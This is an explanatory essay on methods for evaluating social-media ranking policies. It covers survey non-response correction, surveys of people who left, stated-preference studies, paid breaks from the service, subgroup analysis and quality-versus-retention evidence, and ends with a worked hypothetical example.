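The usual method is to ask users a question about one item. Small changes in wording change the answers a lot. Participants in the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper said that it is hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube has tried a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", so that most of its options distinguish degrees of praise.

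*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues) describes a large Google service where users respond to about 2% of surveys, and respond more often when they are satisfied. Suppose 1,000 viewings satisfied the user and 1,000 did not, and that users answer a survey after 3% of the satisfying viewings and 1% of the others. The operator receives 30 favourable answers and 10 unfavourable ones, and concludes that 75% of viewings were satisfying, although only half were.

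The standard correction is inverse propensity weighting. A model predicts the chance $p_i$ that this user would answer a survey about this item, and each answer $s_i$ then counts $1/p_i$ times:

$$\hat s = \frac{\sum_i s_i/p_i}{\sum_i 1/p_i}.$$

In the example, each favourable answer stands for about 33 viewings and each unfavourable one for 100, which brings the estimate back to 50%. Christakopoulou and colleagues used these weights to train the model that predicts satisfaction for the ranking. They set upper and lower limits on the weights because one answer from a very unlikely respondent could otherwise dominate. In a live test, unsatisfying engagement fell most among people who rarely answer surveys and rose slightly among those who answer most.

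The correction depends on the inputs the model uses to predict $p_i$. These describe the user, the item and the situation, but they don't include the answer itself, which is missing whenever the user doesn't respond. If these inputs don't differ between satisfied and dissatisfied users, the model predicts 2% for everyone, all weights are equal, and the estimate stays at 75%.

Random assignment does not remove the problem either. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) addresses A/B tests in which the new version changes who responds to the survey. Suppose that both versions satisfy 60% of users, and that 3% of satisfied users and 1% of dissatisfied users answer the survey under the old version. The survey shows 82% satisfied. If the new version makes it easier to skip a bad video, and only 0.5% of dissatisfied users answer, the survey shows 90% satisfied, although the true share is still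 60%.

TikTok trains on two surveys of this kind and corrects for non-response in the same way. One asks users whether they liked a video. The other asks whether it belongs on the platform and, if not, why. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) reports that after the resulting model launched, the share of survey answers calling a video inappropriate fell by 2.06%, reports by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. The first figure comes from the same kind of survey answers that the model is trained on. Reports and dislikes are better evidence because users volunteer them, but they measure only complaints, which can be rare even when a feed is dull.

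As with Meta's survey about returning, no weighting can supply the answers of people who have already left, for whom $p_i$ is zero.

### Asking people who left

To hear from people who have left, an operator would have to contact them by email or phone, preferably with a payment for replying.

Surveying recent leavers is useful because it gives equal weight to each user who joins. In a steady state, as many users of each type leave as join, so the people who left this month have the same mix of types as the people who join.

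This works only if the operator asks departing users about their whole stay. A user's last week was probably worse than average, and memories of earlier weeks may have faded. The first people to leave under a new policy are also mostly the ones who like it least, so in a short experiment the operator should combine their answers with those of people who joined at the same time and stayed.

Most leavers will ignore the message. If 30% reply and 40% of those were satisfied, satisfied repliers make up 12% of all leavers. The share of all leavers who were satisfied could then be anywhere from 12%, if nobody else was, to 82%, if everyone else was. The operator can narrow this range by trying harder to get answers from a small random sample of those who didn't reply. Suppose it offers 100 of them more money and 80 answer, of whom 16 were satisfied. Then between 16 and 36 of the 100 were satisfied,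 so the share among all leavers is between about 23% and 37%, ignoring sampling error.

Users' stated reasons for leaving are less trustworthy than their ratings. Someone who left because their card expired may remember leaving out of boredom. People also can't easily describe recommendations they never received, so the operator could show them two sample feeds, one from each policy, and ask which they would have preferred.

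### Independent ratings of what people saw

Raters can judge whether a claim is true, a headline matches its story, or a video was copied from someone else without knowing how the user reacted. Facebook has used professional raters, fact-checkers' labels and "click gap", which compares a site's traffic from Facebook with its traffic from the rest of the web. These measures catch faults that viewers enjoy or do not notice. Cunningham and colleagues cite an analysis of the 20 most-viewed links and posts that Facebook disclosed in 2021 and 2022. Between 60% and 80% failed a basic check, for instance because the account was anonymous or the material was unoriginal.

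The sample of items for rating should give each user equal weight. A random sample of everything the service showed would consist mostly of what heavy users saw. Drawing twenty items from each new user's first month avoids this and includes what people saw before they left.

Ratings of the posts a platform has shown cannot show how quality and engagement are related across its whole catalogue. Suppose that half of all posts are engaging and half are good, independently of each other, and that the platform shows every post that is engaging or good. Half of the engaging posts it shows are good, but all of the unengaging ones are, because it shows an unengaging post only if it is good. An analyst looking at these posts would find that the engaging ones are worse, purely because of how the platform selected them. Cunningham and colleagues warn about such inferences, although many of the workshop's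 participants believed from other evidence that the negative relationship was real and large.

Raters also miss whether the content interests the user, so a feed of accurate, well-made videos about subjects that bore the user will score perfectly. Once a platform ranks by a classifier trained on ratings, the classifier's scores are no longer an independent check on quality, so people have to rate fresh samples.

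### What people ask for and what they watch

What users say they want to see is a measure between behaviour and outside ratings. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared these stated preferences with Twitter's ranking. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets each user would have seen in the engagement-based timeline, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants read the tweets in random order and, for each one, said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

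Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those tweets were also much angrier. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the engagement-based timeline makes people spend more time on the service, so an operator who looked only at usage would not have noticed the problem with political tweets.

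The researchers then built a third timeline from the ten tweets that each participant rated best. Selecting tweets this way guaranteed a good result on stated preference, so the other outcomes are more informative. The tweets were less angry and less partisan. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. What users want on reflection can therefore conflict with an outside standard such as fairness. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, most of that problem disappeared. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall.

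In October 2026, Meta introduced Facebook controls that let users write requests in ordinary language and combine those requests with existing signals. Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, asks what happens when a request conflicts with what the user does next. He proposes testing corrections over time, such as by checking whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date or whether "show less" reduces a topic relative to a suitable baseline. These tests check whether the controls work as promised, but not whether users are better off.

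Behavioural predictions may be a poor guide to such requests. At Meta, Xu and colleagues compared posts that matched a user's expressed preferences with posts that did not. The existing ranker's predicted chance that the user would press "Show less" was almost the same for both, with 90th percentiles of 0.208 and 0.199. Their system re-ranks posts using the preferences directly. They tested it for several months on adults in the United States and Canada, using one-tap feedback options that a language model wrote for each post, but did not test free text. Dismissals fell by 1.70% and dislikes by 2.74%, while consumption of new interests rose by 0.16%. Showing the options without re-ranking did not significantly improve any of these measures. The results do not include retention.

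Users' written descriptions of what they want are also incomplete. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 400 people described a feed they would like on Bluesky. A language model then interviewed some of them about the feed's purpose, its topics and the kinds of post they would welcome or dislike. The rest got similar instructions and revised their descriptions alone. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the new feed and 29% preferred the one based on their first description. Those who revised alone were split almost evenly. If users dislike a feed that follows their instructions exactly, the instructions may be incomplete.

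A larger difficulty is that hardly anyone uses controls. On most platforms in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop, only a few per cent of users used any ranking control beyond following accounts. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that people who give no input will mostly get the ordinary ranking. A hard-to-please user has more reason than most to write an instruction, but may close the app instead.

### Paying people to stay away

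None of these methods compares using the service with not using it. An operator, or more credibly an outside researcher, can do this by recruiting people who would accept a payment to stay off the service for four weeks. A random half are then paid to stay off. Afterwards, everyone answers the same questions about how the month went and names a price for another month away. If the people who stayed away are at least as content as the rest and now ask for less money, much of their earlier use was probably habit. Allcott and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which they paid people to use apps less, and some of the reduction persisted after the payments stopped.

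The answers depend on when the questions are asked, because people may miss an app badly for a few days and hardly at all after three weeks. The test also measures the value of access while everyone else, including their friends, stays on the app. Bursztyn and colleagues found in a study of students that this can differ greatly from the value of everyone leaving together.

The test described so far evaluates the whole service. To evaluate a reward, the researcher must also randomise which policy people had before the break and compare the break's effect under each policy. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two groups, a study needs about 6,300 people in each. To have the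 same chance of detecting that a break's effect is 0.05 standard deviations larger under one policy than under the other, it needs about 50,000 people in total. A study would need far fewer people to detect dissatisfaction large enough to change how they value the service.

### Results for hard-to-please users

An average can hide a large effect on a few people. Cunningham and colleagues note that an average change of 1% may be a 10% change for a tenth of users. They point to work at YouTube that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it, instead of among users on average. Some workshop participants often saw large differences in effect between countries, between age groups, and between frequent and occasional users. Others found that most changes affected everyone in about the same proportion.

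An operator must identify hard-to-please users without relying on the policies under test. It can, for example, show every newcomer the same few randomly chosen items in the first week and classify users by how many they like. The classification is then fixed before the policies can influence it. Some users will be misclassified, which makes hard-to-please users and other users look more alike than they are.

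The operator should also name the group in advance. Someone who checks twenty unrelated groups at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect even if the policy affects no one.

### Whether quality and retention conflict

The workshop's participants generally believed that many kinds of quality metric increase long-term retention. The strongest public evidence comes from holdout experiments at Facebook and YouTube, where the benefits of demoting poor content appeared only after months or years. At Facebook, the terms that penalized clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements had the largest effect. This makes sense because users who open such pages soon realize they got nothing from the click.

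Platforms have other reasons to rank by quality, however, including pressure from advertisers and regulators, so the fact that they do it does not prove it is profitable. Companies are also more likely to keep and describe the quality measures that helped. Removing engagement predictions altogether clearly reduces use. When researchers gave some users roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, because the normal ranking had also included quality terms.

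The most direct test so far, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), comes from outside the companies. The researchers used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers, over six months around the 2024 American election. They assigned each person to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. Two alternatives moved constructive posts up, and one of them also moved toxic posts down. Another two replaced political posts, either with posts that defied party stereotypes or with posts likely to appeal to both parties. The fifth added news from 95 credible sources.

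Across all five rankers, an index of hostility between party supporters fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants' reports of their own experience got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. Adding news reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations and worsened reported experience by 0.068, and did not measurably improve participants' knowledge of the news. The ranker that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced hostility by about as much and did not significantly worsen reported experience.

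Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's current ranking is not necessarily the best available trade-off between its own interests and society's. The result for X supports this, but it measures minutes of use rather than retention, and people who dislike a changed feed on a computer can still use their phones. Although 17,095 people installed the extension, the analysis covers only those who kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. Responses fell from 16,823 in the first survey to 3,739 in the last. The researchers found no difference in dropout between the groups, which makes serious bias less likely.

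A platform that has tuned its ranking to maximise retention can usually improve quality with little loss of retention, even if the two conflict. Near the maximum, small changes in the ranking weights have almost no effect on retention, and the loss grows roughly with the square of the change. If one step towards quality reduces retention by 0.01%, two steps reduce it by about 0.04% and ten steps by about 1%, while the gain in quality may grow in proportion to the number of steps. On the same platform, raising quality may increase retention at some weights and reduce it at others.

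The answer also depends on what the operator means by quality. Removing clickbait improves quality both in users' reflective judgement and by an outside standard, and it has the best evidence of long-run benefit. Adding news that users did not ask for improves quality by an outside standard but makes their experience somewhat worse, and there is less reason to expect them to stay for it.

### The tests on the invented platform

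Suppose that the satisfaction rates in the three-policy example are what users would say on reflection, that everyone answers truthfully, and that the outside option is worth 0.3. The tests would give these results in the steady state:

| Test | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of current users | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Survey of people who left, about their whole stay | 0.525 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
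| Survey of current hard-to-please users | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Paid break for current users (value lost by staying away) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Paid break for newcomers | 0.225 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The operator can distinguish B from A only by reaching people who left or by looking at hard-to-please users separately. A survey of current users ranks A first even if everyone responds, and so does paying current users to take a break, because both methods sample only the people who remain. Offering the paid break to a random sample of new users corrects this.

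B and C are easier to tell apart on these assumptions, since B scores higher in every row. But C's content may please people in the moment. If 85% of C's easy-to-please users praised items straight after viewing, but only half were still glad the next day, C would score 0.74 in a survey of current users, above B. Asking users a day later would reveal the difference, as would a paid break. Comparing what people request with what they watch should also help, because habitual viewing probably differs more from what people say they want. That comparison would do little to separate B from A, because most people with unmet requests have already left A.

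Independent ratings could favour any of the three, because the example doesn't specify how accurate or well made the items are. An operator who can afford only one test should follow everyone who joined in a given week, including those who leave, survey them at least a day after a visit, and report the answers of hard-to-please users separately.
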